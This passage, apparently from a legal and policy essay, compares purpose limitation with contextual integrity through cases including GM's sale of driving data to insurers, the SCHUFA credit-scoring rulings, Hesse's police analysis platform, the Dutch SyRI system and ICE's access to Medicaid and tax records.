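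An insurer may also not need the hospital's model, because it could give a general-purpose model a transcript of a call and ask whether the speaker sounds depressed. The answer might be worse than the hospital model's, but the insurer may not need much accuracy to decide whom to avoid. The proposal therefore works best for models with a narrow purpose and sensitive training data, like the one Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe. For general-purpose models, a list of forbidden uses would be easier to write and follow.

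The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk based on a related concept, their "intended purpose". This is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. High-risk uses include recruitment and the pricing of life and health insurance. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Once these postponed rules apply, the insurer would therefore have to manage the psychiatric model's risks, document how it works and provide for human oversight.

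These duties would make the reuse more careful, but they would not prevent it. The Act's test is whether a system is safe enough for its new purpose, not whether the people behind the training data would recognise that purpose. The Act comes closest to the proposal in its data governance rules, which require providers of high-risk systems to consider where their data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. The insurer would not have to consider the original purpose of the hospital's recordings, because they were anonymous. Even where this duty applies, the Act does not forbid a use simply because the purposes differ.

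In January 2024, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier objected that the proposed Act concentrated on intended uses and neglected potential ones, and that its exemptions for open-source and generative models were too generous. The final Act gives providers of general-purpose models some duties, such as documentation and a policy on copyright, but none of them limits a model to the purposes for which its data was collected. The provider also states the intended purpose itself, just as a controller sets its own purposes under the GDPR.

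Enforcement would be difficult even for narrow models. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the GDPR's purpose limitation rule "rather toothless", yet their proposal would give regulators more to trace, including anonymous datasets and chains of models built on other models. A model is a file, and copying it leaves no trace on the original. If the insurer builds it into a larger system, an inspector may need the training records to find it. A register would help regulators oversee honest developers, but they could not use it to find a buyer who hadn't reported the model.

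The rule would be easiest to enforce while the original institution controls the model. A hospital could keep its model inside a secure environment, as the Foresight team had to, or let outsiders query it without giving them the weights. Once the hospital publishes the weights, the law could still deter a large insurer, which has auditors and supervisors, but it would do little about a small recruitment firm abroad.

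### Whether a model can flow

Contextual integrity can treat a model as an information flow if someone could extract facts about particular people from it. Selling a chatbot that has memorised a patient's letters passes those letters to the buyer, and an evaluator can name the patient as the subject. Nobody can recover a patient from the psychiatric model, so when the hospital passes it to the insurer, the flow has a sender and a recipient but no subject. The model contains a general relationship between speech and illness, much as a medical textbook does, and people don't generally think that selling a textbook violates the privacy of the patients whose cases went into it. An insurer can run the model on thousands of calls a day, which makes it more dangerous than a textbook but does not make it information about anyone.

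Contextual integrity applies easily to the later use of the model. When the insurer runs the model on a call, the applicant is the subject, the insurer is the recipient and the type of information is an estimate of her mental health. Insurers sometimes ask about mental illness openly on a form, and she can then decide how to answer or go elsewhere. Listening to her voice for signs of depression while she asks about prices breaks that norm. This would be equally true if the insurer had trained the model on its own recordings, so contextual integrity protects the applicant here and purpose limitation for models does not.

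The theory also gives grounds to object to the sale on the patients' behalf, even though the insurer receives no information about them. The patients gave the hospital their recordings for psychiatric research, and that condition can reasonably also cover what the researchers make from the recordings, so the hospital breaks it by selling the model to an insurer. The same reasoning applied to the pharmacy's chatbot, and it has the same weakness here, because someone has to work out terms that nobody wrote down.

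Neither argument gives a reason to control the model before anyone misuses it, which is what Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want most. Nissenbaum's comparison with fertiliser bombs may help them, because a government may restrict the ingredients even though they are harmless on their own. An evaluator could treat the psychiatric model as such an ingredient without pretending that it is a flow of information. Doctors have good uses for the model, as farmers do for fertiliser, so a register of who holds it makes more sense than a ban. But a register of models would be harder to keep accurate than one of fertiliser, because a buyer can copy a model and give the copy away.

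## Driving records and insolvency notices used to score people

American car insurers have bought reports on how particular people drive, based on data that General Motors (GM) had collected to provide services to drivers. In Germany, the credit agency SCHUFA kept records of people's insolvencies long after the public register had deleted them. In both cases, other companies used the data to help decide whom to accept as a customer and on what terms.

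### How braking data reached insurers

GM's OnStar service can call an ambulance after a crash or give a driver directions. The FTC set out in its complaint how data got from the car to the insurer:

1. GM enrolled buyers in OnStar while they were still at the dealership. A single button on one screen accepted both maintenance alerts and Smart Driver, a feature that gave people feedback and badges for their driving. Many did not realise they had joined Smart Driver.
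2. The car then recorded hard braking, hard acceleration, seat belt use and speeds above 80 miles an hour, along with the time, the place and the vehicle's identification number. It sent the records to GM at the end of each trip.
3. GM sold the records, with names and addresses, to two consumer reporting agencies, which are companies that compile files on people for lenders, insurers and others. It agreed terms with Verisk in December 2016 and with LexisNexis in August 2019.
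4. The agencies used the vehicle number to match events to people, and compiled reports that typically covered six months.
5. Insurers used the reports to refuse or cancel policies or to raise premiums. Many drivers first heard of the reports when an insurer notified them of such a decision.

The vehicle number identifies a car, not whoever is driving it, so a report on one person could presumably include her husband's braking.

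GM ran a second program that recorded location every three seconds, eventually in about nine million vehicles. It licensed this data to Wejo, a British data company, and later to the consulting firm Jacobs. Their customers used it for purposes such as planning roads, choosing sites for shops and analysing outdoor advertising. One car's records were precise enough to follow it around a hospital parking garage.

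GM ended its agreements with both agencies in March 2024, after the New York Times reported on the sales. It had made about $20 million from the sales. Other carmakers sold data for much less. US senators Wyden and Markey found that Verisk paid Honda $25,920 for data from 97,000 cars, or about 26 cents a car, which is far less than a driver could lose through a single premium increase.

### What the FTC ordered

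The FTC's cases against Everalbum and OkCupid relied on the companies' misleading statements. The FTC charged GM with deception too, because GM had presented Smart Driver as a way for drivers to assess themselves. It also charged that selling the data without express consent was unfair, because drivers lost money and privacy and could not have avoided this without knowing about the sales. The unfairness charge is closer to purpose limitation, since a practice can be unfair even if the company never promised anything. But it still depends on the lack of consent, not on how much the new use differed from the original one.

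GM settled without admitting the allegations. The FTC proposed the order in January 2025, when Lina Khan was chair, and finalised it unchanged a year later under her successor, Andrew Ferguson. California reached its own settlement with GM in May 2026.

| Term | FTC order, 13 January 2026 | California judgment, 12 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | GM drivers across the United States, for 20 years | OnStar customers in California, mostly for five years |
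| Sharing with consumer reporting agencies | Banned for five years, even with consent | Banned for five years without consent |
| Other collection, use and sharing | Separate consent for each unrelated service, with exceptions | The same |
| Data GM already held | Delete within 180 days, with exceptions | The same |
| Penalty | None | $12.75 million |

Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, GM may use driving data only for the specific purpose for which it collected them, unless the driver consents or an exception applies. This is effectively purpose limitation, imposed on a single company. But one broad exception allows GM to use identifiable records without consent to develop products and technology, as long as it doesn't use them for marketing and gives outsiders only de-identified versions. GM could therefore still train its own model of dangerous driving on identifiable records.

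The order is less clear about scores. It covers data that an algorithm derives from a car's records, but only location data and listed events such as hard braking, so a number that only rates a driver's risk may fall outside that definition. GM must also ask the companies that received the data to delete it, and must stop sharing data with any company that has not confirmed receiving the request. A company can confirm receipt without deleting the data, and the order does not require the agencies to discard any model they built with it.

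GM said its commitments went "above and beyond existing law", according to Insurance Journal (2025). Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers' Data* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Georgia let most claims in a proposed class action proceed, including some against the two agencies. He may have to decide how much of what GM promised was already required by law.

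### California's purpose limitation rule

Texas had sued GM in August 2024 under its law against deceptive trade practices. California went further and argued that GM had broken a purpose limitation rule.

In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), the state argued that drivers had let GM collect their data to get OnStar and Smart Driver, not to help insurers set rates. It said GM could not defend the sales as a compatible further purpose because it had never disclosed them. Disclosure probably would not have helped, the state added, comparing the sales to the regulations' example of the cloud storage company and its face recognition service. The state also argued that an unlawful purpose could probably never be compatible, and California forbids insurers from using this kind of driving data to set premiums.

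The point about disclosure matters most for other companies. Loeb & Loeb's *Unpacking California's Record CCPA Settlement with GM Over Connected Vehicle Data Sales* (2026) concludes that California treats purpose limitation as a restriction on how companies use data, as well as a duty to inform people. On that reading, the pharmacy chain could not justify its chatbot by printing a broader purpose on the application form. But the state said only that GM's use was "likely" incompatible, and GM settled without admitting liability, so no court has ruled on the argument. *California Announces Largest CCPA Penalty to Date* (2026), from the law firm Akin, advises companies to update their privacy disclosures before they reuse existing data for AI. That is sensible, but a new disclosure may not be enough if California's argument is right.

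California also enforced its data minimisation rule for the first time. GM had apparently kept all its driving data since 2016, although OnStar no longer needed it. It had also sold LexisNexis data on where people parked, which LexisNexis did not use to rate drivers. Verisk's contract had forbidden GM to send precise locations. GM's 2019 privacy policy required it to use data in ways "consistent with the context of collection", a standard close to contextual integrity. The policy did not prevent the sales, and GM could not find any assessment of their risks written at the time.

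California drivers seem to have escaped higher premiums anyway. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) attributes this to the state's insurance law, which left insurers no lawful use for the reports. This is good evidence that lawmakers can protect people by restricting how recipients use data, even when the rules on senders fail. But the insurance law did not protect drivers' privacy, because LexisNexis still received the locations of their parked cars, which could reveal a visit to a clinic or a place of worship.

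### Insolvency notices kept after the register deleted them

A German court can release people from the debts they still owe after insolvency proceedings. The public insolvency register shows this release, called a discharge, for six months. The credit agency SCHUFA copied the notices and kept them for three years, the period set by the industry's code of conduct. Two people asked SCHUFA to delete their notices, and it refused. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse would not order the deletion, so they took the commissioner to court.

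On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in their favour (C-26/22 and C-64/22). SCHUFA could rely only on legitimate interests as a legal basis (Taylor Wessing, 2023), and the Court held that after six months the interests of the people concerned outweighed those of SCHUFA and its customers. Keeping the data longer was therefore unlawful, and a code of conduct could not change that. A discharge is supposed to let someone take part in economic life again (DataGuidance), and the Court considered it of existential importance to the person (JD Supra). The Court also doubted whether an agency may keep a "shadow database" even while the register still shows the notice, but left that question to the German court.

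The compatibility test played no part in the decision. SCHUFA could have argued, like a company that scrapes websites, that it had collected the notices for its own purpose from the start. Its purpose was also fairly close to the register's. An EU regulation cited in the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) describes insolvency registers as a way to inform creditors and courts, and SCHUFA informs lenders. A comparison of purposes might well have favoured SCHUFA, even in the third year.

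Contextual integrity better explains what was wrong. The law made the notices public for a limited time, and that limit is a transmission principle. The limit is a compromise between creditors, who want to know about a borrower's past, and people who need a fresh start. When SCHUFA kept its copy past that limit, it changed the transmission principle but not the subject or the type of information. The Court reached its result by balancing interests, but it too relied heavily on the period German lawmakers had chosen.

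### When a score counts as a decision

In a second case decided the same day (C-634/21), a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms. It treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and pointed out that lenders made the decisions.

According to Mondaq, an agency calculates such a score by placing a person in a group with comparable characteristics and predicting that she will behave as the group did. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits, with some exceptions, fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself such a decision if the score plays a determining role in whether a bank grants credit. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency, having made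 no decision, would not have to.

Under the ruling, an agency can still use scores in this way if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with proper safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether Germany had such a law. A bank can also give the score less weight and have an employee make the decision. This would protect applicants only if the employee considers their circumstances rather than simply following the score.

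An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data (C-203/22). A mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides what the person may see. In the earlier SCHUFA litigation, the Court's Advocate General had suggested disclosing the factors and their weights at an aggregate level, according to JD Supra.

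These rights would have helped some of GM's drivers. LexisNexis's reports listed each event with its date and time, but a driver could not learn from them how much each hard brake added to her premium. She could learn that from an explanation, but only after the insurer had scored her, and the explanation would not address whether the insurer should have received her braking data at all.

### Why scores strain both tests

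Purpose limitation depends on why a controller collected the data. An agency creates a score rather than collecting it, and creates it to sell, so the score never changes purpose and the test can apply only to the data used to make it. Applying the test was manageable with GM, which both collected the driving records and sold them. It would be harder with an agency that combined driving records, unpaid bills and public notices into a single number, because someone would have to trace each piece of data to its source and compare the purposes one by one.

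The factor on the nature of the data also works badly. A single hard brake does not seem sensitive, but a score based on hundreds of them may decide whether someone can afford to drive to work. A regulator who looks mainly at the inputs will underestimate how much the data can affect people. The factor on consequences can correct this, but only if the controller already knows what score the data will produce and who will use it.

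Contextual integrity judges a score by what the recipient learns from it. That test had a clear result for the pharmacy's health-risk score, but the result is less clear for GM's drivers, because a car insurer is a proper recipient of information about how someone drives and already asks about accidents and speeding tickets. The objection therefore has to be about the sender and the terms of the transfer. Drivers gave GM the records to get help in an emergency or to improve their driving, and had no chance to refuse the sale or explain the results.

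A driver who installs her insurer's own app sends the insurer much the same information without breaking any norm. Under contextual integrity, GM's sales can therefore be wrong even if a nearly identical score from the app is acceptable. Purpose limitation leads to the same result, because the app's purpose from the start is to price insurance.

The two tests also agree about credit scores in car insurance. Many American insurers use a customer's credit record to price a policy, though California, Massachusetts, Michigan and Hawaii forbid them to consult it. A lender calculates a credit score to predict whether someone will repay a loan. When a car insurer uses it as a sign of careful driving, both the purpose and the context change, and the customer has no obvious way to know that a late card payment could raise her premium.

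### Whether AI can infer anything from anything

Some privacy scholars see little point in protecting health data more strictly than other data if AI can work out someone's health or politics from mouse clicks or electricity use. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call giving up on categories such as health data "privacy nihilism", and argue that it relies on an exaggerated belief in what AI can do.

Much of their evidence concerns conceptual overfitting (forcing complex concepts onto convenient data), which they find at three stages of building a model. Developers first collect data because it is easy to get, not because it captures what they want to measure. Next they need labelled examples to train on. They may pay people to sort photographs by race and settle disagreements by majority vote, which makes a contested judgment look like a fact. Finally they measure accuracy against those labels. A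 model's 72 per cent accuracy at guessing political orientation from faces does not show what the model has detected or whether it would work elsewhere.

Errors can also accumulate through what Engelmann and Nissenbaum call "proxy hopping". In one study, researchers used a phone's motion sensor to infer how its owner was moving, then used that inferred movement to infer the owner's emotions. A mistake at the first step makes the second less reliable. Engelmann and Nissenbaum contrast such work with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, whose developers could rely on decades of carefully labelled data from more than 50,000 biologists.

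By these standards, a driving score is better founded than an estimate of depression from the colours in someone's photographs. Hard braking has an understandable connection with accidents, and an insurer can compare its predictions with later claims. But the score is still an imperfect proxy, since a driver may brake hard because a child has run into the road, and a nurse on night shifts will often drive late. The insurer may accept such errors because its predictions are good enough on average, but the nurse has no reason to, so the right to an explanation matters even when a score is statistically useful.

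The criticism applies less well to large language models. *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 worked out that a Reddit user lived in Melbourne from a mention of waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with that city. This inference has a sound basis, and a person who knew the city could have made it. Ogbogu concludes that companies should have to test what their models can infer about people. Such tests would be useful for traits like health or income, but nobody could test for every fact that a general-purpose model might infer from an ordinary remark.

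Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that inference remains a serious problem for laws based only on types of data, and they want lawmakers to use the other parameters as well. The GM settlements partly do this by restricting who may receive driving data and requiring consent to most transfers. California's insurance law had already shown that a limit on the recipient can work even after the data have leaked. These rules do not depend on how much AI can infer, so privacy law could keep its sensitive categories and still restrict harmful uses of ordinary data.

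### The case for accurate scores

Insurers and lenders have a good argument for scoring. An insurer that cannot tell careful drivers from reckless ones has to charge them similar prices, so careful drivers pay for other people's accidents. Driving records are also arguably a fairer basis for prices than age, address or credit history, because drivers can change how they drive. Two trade associations, one for insurers and one for the consumer data industry, asked the FTC to drop the ban on sharing with consumer reporting agencies. According to the FTC (2026), they argued that the ban would hurt consumers, limit competition in insurance priced on driving, and burden smaller insurers.

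The FTC replied that drivers could still send their data directly to an insurer through an app or a device in the car. This is a good answer for drivers who want a discount, but it is less convincing for small insurers, which may not be able to afford an app and could otherwise buy the data from an agency. Still, the associations' argument is much stronger for sharing that drivers know about than for what GM did, because a driver who doesn't know that her insurer sees her braking has no financial reason to brake more gently. Secret sales may even make the roads less safe if people who want to improve their driving avoid features like Smart Driver for fear of a higher premium.

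If most careful drivers join voluntary programmes that offer a discount for sharing their data, insurers may assume that anyone who refuses is a bad risk and charge them more. Drivers could still refuse, but they would be paying for their privacy. Regulators could limit the discount, though careful drivers would then pay a little more.

Lenders can also argue that the law obliges them to check whether borrowers can repay. Under the EU's 2008 consumer credit directive, which the CJEU cited in the insolvency cases, lenders should not lend irresponsibly and should consult databases where necessary. These checks also protect borrowers from debts they cannot afford. If lenders know less about past insolvencies, they may charge everyone slightly more or refuse people they would otherwise accept.

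An old insolvency record may well help predict whether someone will repay a loan. The CJEU's ruling still requires credit agencies to delete it after six months, because a person whose debts a court has discharged needs to be able to rent a flat or open an account. The resulting scores are less accurate, and lenders and their other customers bear the cost.

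## Police, welfare and immigration records pooled for analysis

People cannot switch to a different police force or tax office the way a driver who objects to GM's sale of braking data can buy another make of car. Governments also collect much of their data under compulsion, or from people who badly need help. For a long time these records stayed separate in practice because reading the files took so much labour, but software can now search them together.

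### Hesse's police platform

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis program from the American company Palantir, for its police and named it hessenDATA. The platform automatically took in data from three police databases, including the case management system, where officers record practically everything they deal with. That system covers witnesses, people who reported crimes and people in traffic accidents as well as suspects. Officers could also analyse the contents of seized phones. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), 2,099 people had access in December 2022, and the police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year.

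Hesse passed a law to cover the platform in 2018. Hamburg passed a very similar one in 2019 but had not used it by the time of the judgment. Hesse justified its law partly by citing the murders by the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group that killed ten people in several states while separate investigations failed to connect the killings. The state argued that signs of serious crime go unnoticed when each database has its own purpose limits and authorised users. This is a difficult argument for defenders of purpose limitation, although later inquiries also blamed investigators who had wrongly suspected the victims' families.

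The court accepted that the aim was legitimate and that automated analysis could find things officers would otherwise miss. The 14,000 cases suggest that the police found the platform useful, but they do not show how many crimes it prevented.

### Using old data for a new investigation

A separate EU directive covers police work, so the GDPR's compatibility factors did not apply. The court relied on the right to informational self-determination, which it had derived from the German constitution in 1983. Under this right, the police may use data beyond the investigation that produced them only if a law authorises that use. The limits on that law depend on whether the purpose has changed.

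The purpose stays the same if the same authority uses the data for the same task and to protect the same legal interests, such as people's lives. Officers may then treat the data as a lead in a later investigation, even if they cannot yet show the degree of suspicion or danger they needed to collect the data. The exception is data from bugged homes and hacked computers, which officers may reuse only if there is an acute danger or at least an identifiable one.

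When police want to use data for a new purpose, the court applies a test it calls hypothetical recollection. It asks whether the constitution would let them collect the data again for that purpose by comparably intrusive means. Suppose officers tap a phone to stop a kidnapping, and hear one caller admit to stealing a bicycle and another discuss a planned murder. They may not use the first call to investigate the theft, because a stolen bicycle would not have justified a phone tap. Preventing a murder would have, so they may use the second call if it gives them something specific to investigate.

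In this test, the German court compares the seriousness of the two purposes and does not require them to be related. The kidnapping and the murder may have no link of the kind that the EU's Court of Justice looked for in *Digi*, but they are about equally serious. If the police obtained data by intrusive means, they can reuse it only for serious purposes, however closely a less serious one is connected with the original.

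Using data that another authority collected always counts as a change of purpose, even if the data are already in the police's own system. Officers using a platform like Hesse's have to know where each item came from to follow these rules, so the court said that the police must label the data. Everyone at the hearing agreed that nobody was doing so. Hamburg's lawyer suggested that one could read the state's law as exempting the analysis from purpose limitation altogether.

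The court based its decision on what the software adds to the data. It did not rule on whether either state had respected purpose limitation, because the complainants had not argued the point well enough.

### Why the analysis is an intrusion of its own

Detectives have always compared files, but the court observed that purpose limitation dates from a time when people did most of this work and could find out only as much as they had time for. Automated analysis is meant to remove that limit. By linking records that reveal little separately, the police can work out where someone goes, whom they know and how they live, or come to suspect them of something nobody had suspected before. Even if every record passes the test of hypothetical recollection, the resulting profile could be more intrusive than anything the police did to collect the records.

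The court therefore treats automated analysis as a separate intrusion and thinks that purpose limitation may be inadequate on its own. How much more the police need depends on what the law lets them do:

| Analysis that the law allows | What the police need |
|---|---|
| Broad data and open-ended methods, which can produce profiles or new suspicions | At least an identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty, the security of the state or something comparably important |
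| A narrower analysis that intrudes less seriously | An identifiable danger to interests of considerable weight, or a particularly important interest without such a danger |
| Only what officers could realistically find by hand, or only a search for dangerous places | Compliance with purpose limitation may be enough |

A danger is identifiable if specific facts indicate what kind of incident may happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and who is likely to be involved. An officer's general experience of crime is not enough.

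Lawmakers who want to let the police analyse data before there is an identifiable danger must narrow both the data and the methods, and set the basic limits in the law itself. They can exclude data from social networks or intelligence services, or data about people with no known connection to a crime. They can also require officers to start from a particular person or fact, instead of letting the software look for statistical oddities. The law must expressly rule out self-learning systems for this early analysis. In other cases the police may use such systems only with special safeguards, because it can be very hard to check how they reached a result.

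bidt's *Artificial intelligence in court* points out that Hesse's software was not AI, but that the wording of the law would have allowed AI. The court judged both laws by what they allowed, which seems hard on Hesse. Its police said they ran precautionary analyses only when they suspected that someone had already committed a serious crime and expected similar ones to follow. But the law contained no such condition, and for some types of crime the police simply assumed that more would follow. Hesse's interior ministry also told the court that nobody in the case management system was "uninvolved". On that view, reporting a burglary is enough to make someone involved.

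The court held that the parts of both laws allowing precautionary analysis were unconstitutional because neither law required an identifiable danger for it. It declared Hamburg's provision void but let Hesse keep using its own under strict conditions until 30 September 2023 at the latest.

### The laws that followed

On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister promised that a legal basis for his state's own analysis system would follow the ruling (Euro Security, *Herrmann*, 2023). *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of such legislation at state and federal level. Two of the new laws already face constitutional complaints. The civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte challenges Bavaria's law in *Verfassungsbeschwerde Art. 61a BayPAG* (2025).

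Police in several states now use automated analysis, and draft laws would extend it to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that these drafts do nothing to stop officers from searching far beyond the relevant data. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, cannot understand why lawmakers have made so little use of the limits the court explained, especially limits on which databases to include.

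One likely reason is that police value these platforms for their breadth. The court also left open whether a law still needs limits on data and methods if it requires an identifiable danger to a particularly important interest. A legislature can therefore adopt this strict threshold without limiting the pool of data, but it can't be sure that the threshold alone is enough.

Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that permanently merging the records is a serious intrusion even before anyone analyzes them, because the pool includes victims, witnesses and bystanders. The laws set no threshold for adding people and no limit on how long they stay in the pool, which Botta considers enough to make the laws unconstitutional. The police can fairly reply that they need a database ready before a child goes missing, but that doesn't explain why it needs to include people who only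 witnessed an accident.

### The Dutch search for benefit fraud

The Dutch government used Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) to look for fraud in social benefits, allowances and taxes. SyRI linked welfare, tax and housing records from different public bodies and flagged people whose combined records suggested a higher risk of fraud. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*).

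The government had a good reason to look for fraud, since taxpayers are less willing to pay for benefits if they think other people cheat. Some comparisons of records are also easy to defend. An applicant can expect a benefits office to check the income she reported against her tax record. SyRI went further by combining many kinds of records to find people nobody had yet suspected.

The court's main objection was that outsiders could not check the system. The government had not published the risk model, so people could not find out why SyRI had flagged them, and the court could not properly assess the danger of discrimination. Nazir notes in *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* that the government used SyRI in so-called problem neighbourhoods. If officials look for fraud only in poor areas, they will find it only there, and the results will appear to justify searching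 those areas again.

After the Dutch ruling, a ministry could try again with a published model and better safeguards. By the German court's standards, publishing the model would probably not be enough for a system this broad, because benefit fraud does not endanger anyone's life. But the German ruling concerned the police, who can follow up a suspicion with a raid or an arrest, so a court might accept a somewhat lower threshold for a welfare office.

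### The Privacy Act and its exceptions

American law had a compatibility test for government records long before either ruling. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to disclose a person's records without that person's written consent, with some exceptions. One covers "routine use", which the Act defines as use for a purpose compatible with the purpose of collection. The agency must publicly announce the routine use in advance.

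A federal appeals court interpreted this fairly strictly in *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989). Navy investigators had given a file on a military reservist to his civilian employer, another federal agency, because it might be relevant to his job. The court held that this was not a compatible purpose and required "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the reasons for gathering the information and for disclosing it.

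But the Act has an exception for law enforcement that doesn't require the new use to be compatible with the purpose for which the records were collected. An agency may give records to another agency for a lawful enforcement activity if the head of the requesting agency asks in writing and specifies which records it wants and why. The Act also protects only citizens and permanent residents. Both gaps became important in 2025, when Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sought health insurance and tax records to find people to deport.

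The Trump administration's case for sharing data went beyond immigration. In March 2025 the president ordered agencies to remove "information silos", arguing that separate records duplicate work and make it harder to detect fraud and overpayments. The argument has some merit, since people sometimes have to give the same documents to several government offices. But it is a better argument for letting a benefits office check someone's income than for giving a patient's address to ICE, because sharing the address has nothing to do with duplicated records.

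### Health insurance records

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, has about 79 million members. The agency that runs it had long refused to share patients' data with ICE, and since at least 2013 ICE's own policy had been not to use such data for immigration enforcement. EPI's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency* says that officials had explicitly told people this when they enrolled. The Medicaid agency began sharing the data in June 2025, and a group of states led by California sued.

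Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the sharing in those states in August. According to Privacy Daily's *Federal Court Blocks HHS From Using State Medicaid Data for Immigration Enforcement* (2025), he objected that the agencies had abandoned a longstanding policy without giving proper reasons, but he saw nothing "categorically unlawful" in immigration authorities obtaining the data.

The agencies then adopted new policies, one of which let ICE use health department data for "any and all law enforcement activities" within its powers, quoted in *Judge allows HHS to share basic info* (2026). On 29 December Chhabria allowed the agencies to share citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number (Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants’ Medicaid data*). He kept the block on everything else because the policies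 did not make clear what other information ICE would get or why ICE needed it. In September 2026 he ruled that ICE could not have the data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*.

The Privacy Act did little to help the states. In the December order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) held that the Act permits disclosure for law enforcement, and that the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, has a right to data from other agencies. The government therefore did not have to show that using the data to find people to deport is compatible with using it to pay for their health care, and showing this would have been very difficult.

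California's attorney general argued that people had signed up for Medicaid on the understanding that the programme would not use their data for anything unrelated to running it, according to *Basic Medicaid data can be shared with ICE* (2026). This argument relies on purpose limitation, but the states won their first injunction under a general law on how agencies make decisions, which lets the government go back on an assurance if it explains itself well enough.

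### Tax records

Taxpayers have stronger protection because Congress wrote a specific rule for their records. Under section 6103 of the tax code, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may give another agency a taxpayer's address for a non-tax criminal investigation. CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* explains that the other agency must first supply the person's name and address. This requirement ensures that investigators already know whom they are looking for and cannot use tax records to find new targets.

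In the summer of 2025, ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS matched 47,289 of them. To check that ICE had supplied an address, the IRS looked only for five or nine digits, the length of a US ZIP code, according to Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns*. The IRS later admitted that it had given ICE additional address information where ICE's own was incomplete. It put such mistakes at less than 5% of the matches (Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*), but Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly counted about 42,695 violations, or about 90% of the matches.

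The federal appeals court in Washington issued two rulings in 2026 on the IRS sharing taxpayer data with immigration authorities, which at first seem to conflict. In February, it refused to block the agreement between the two agencies, in an opinion by Judge Edwards (2026). According to The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing*, the court ruled that a federal statute allows the IRS to share data with other federal agencies. On 8 September, in a different case, the court upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order against the sharing (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*).

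The rulings are consistent because the first concerned the text of the agreement and the second what the IRS did. The court found that the procedure "indisputably contravenes" the statute because the IRS processed huge numbers of records automatically, without anyone reviewing the individual requests (FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*). When the government objected that the order would hinder law enforcement, the judges replied that this was a "gripe with Congress" and that the government has no legitimate interest in criminal investigations that break the law.

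A court in Massachusetts has also blocked the sharing. The government has appealed, arguing that the agreement only clarifies duties the IRS already had, according to Thomson Reuters' *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*. The groups that sued point to decades of assurances from the IRS that taxpayers' information was confidential. Those assurances matter because the IRS issues special numbers to people without Social Security numbers so that they can file taxes, and ICE is looking for many of the people who trusted the IRS enough to apply for one.

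### What the original setting was for

A judge who applies hypothetical re-collection and an evaluator who uses contextual integrity both examine the setting in which the data was collected. The judge considers which purposes the law allowed and how intrusive the collection was, while the evaluator considers why people gave the information and on what terms.

This difference matters most for information that people gave willingly. A woman who reports a violent husband may tell the police her new address and the names of the friends who are hiding her. The police got this information without intruding on her, so hypothetical recollection does relatively little to stop them from reusing it. Under contextual integrity, the terms on which she spoke to the police count heavily. If other women learned that her report had put her and her friends into a chart of her husband's contacts, they might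 not call the police. The German court protects her mainly through its separate rule on analysis, since it counted the inclusion of uninvolved people against both laws.

The transfer of Medicaid addresses to ICE is a similar case. Addresses are not very intimate, and immigration authorities have other lawful ways to find them. A German court would treat the transfer as a change of purpose, but it might well conclude that ICE could have collected the address itself. Contextual integrity gives a much clearer presumption against the transfer, because the patient gave her address to get health care, officials had assured her that they would not use it for immigration enforcement, and ICE may deport her.

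The government can try to rebut that presumption. Enforcing immigration law is a legitimate public aim, and a person with no right to stay in the country arguably has no right to avoid being found. But the purposes of the context, here medical care, also count. In his August ruling, quoted by HIPAA Journal, Chhabria warned that using the data for immigration enforcement "threatens to significantly disrupt the operation of Medicaid". This is very close to Nissenbaum's argument for medical confidentiality, and it applies whether or not a particular patient has a right to stay. EPI expects fear to keep immigrant families, including members who are citizens, away from doctors. How much weight this deserves depends on how many people stay away and whether they would return if the sharing stopped.

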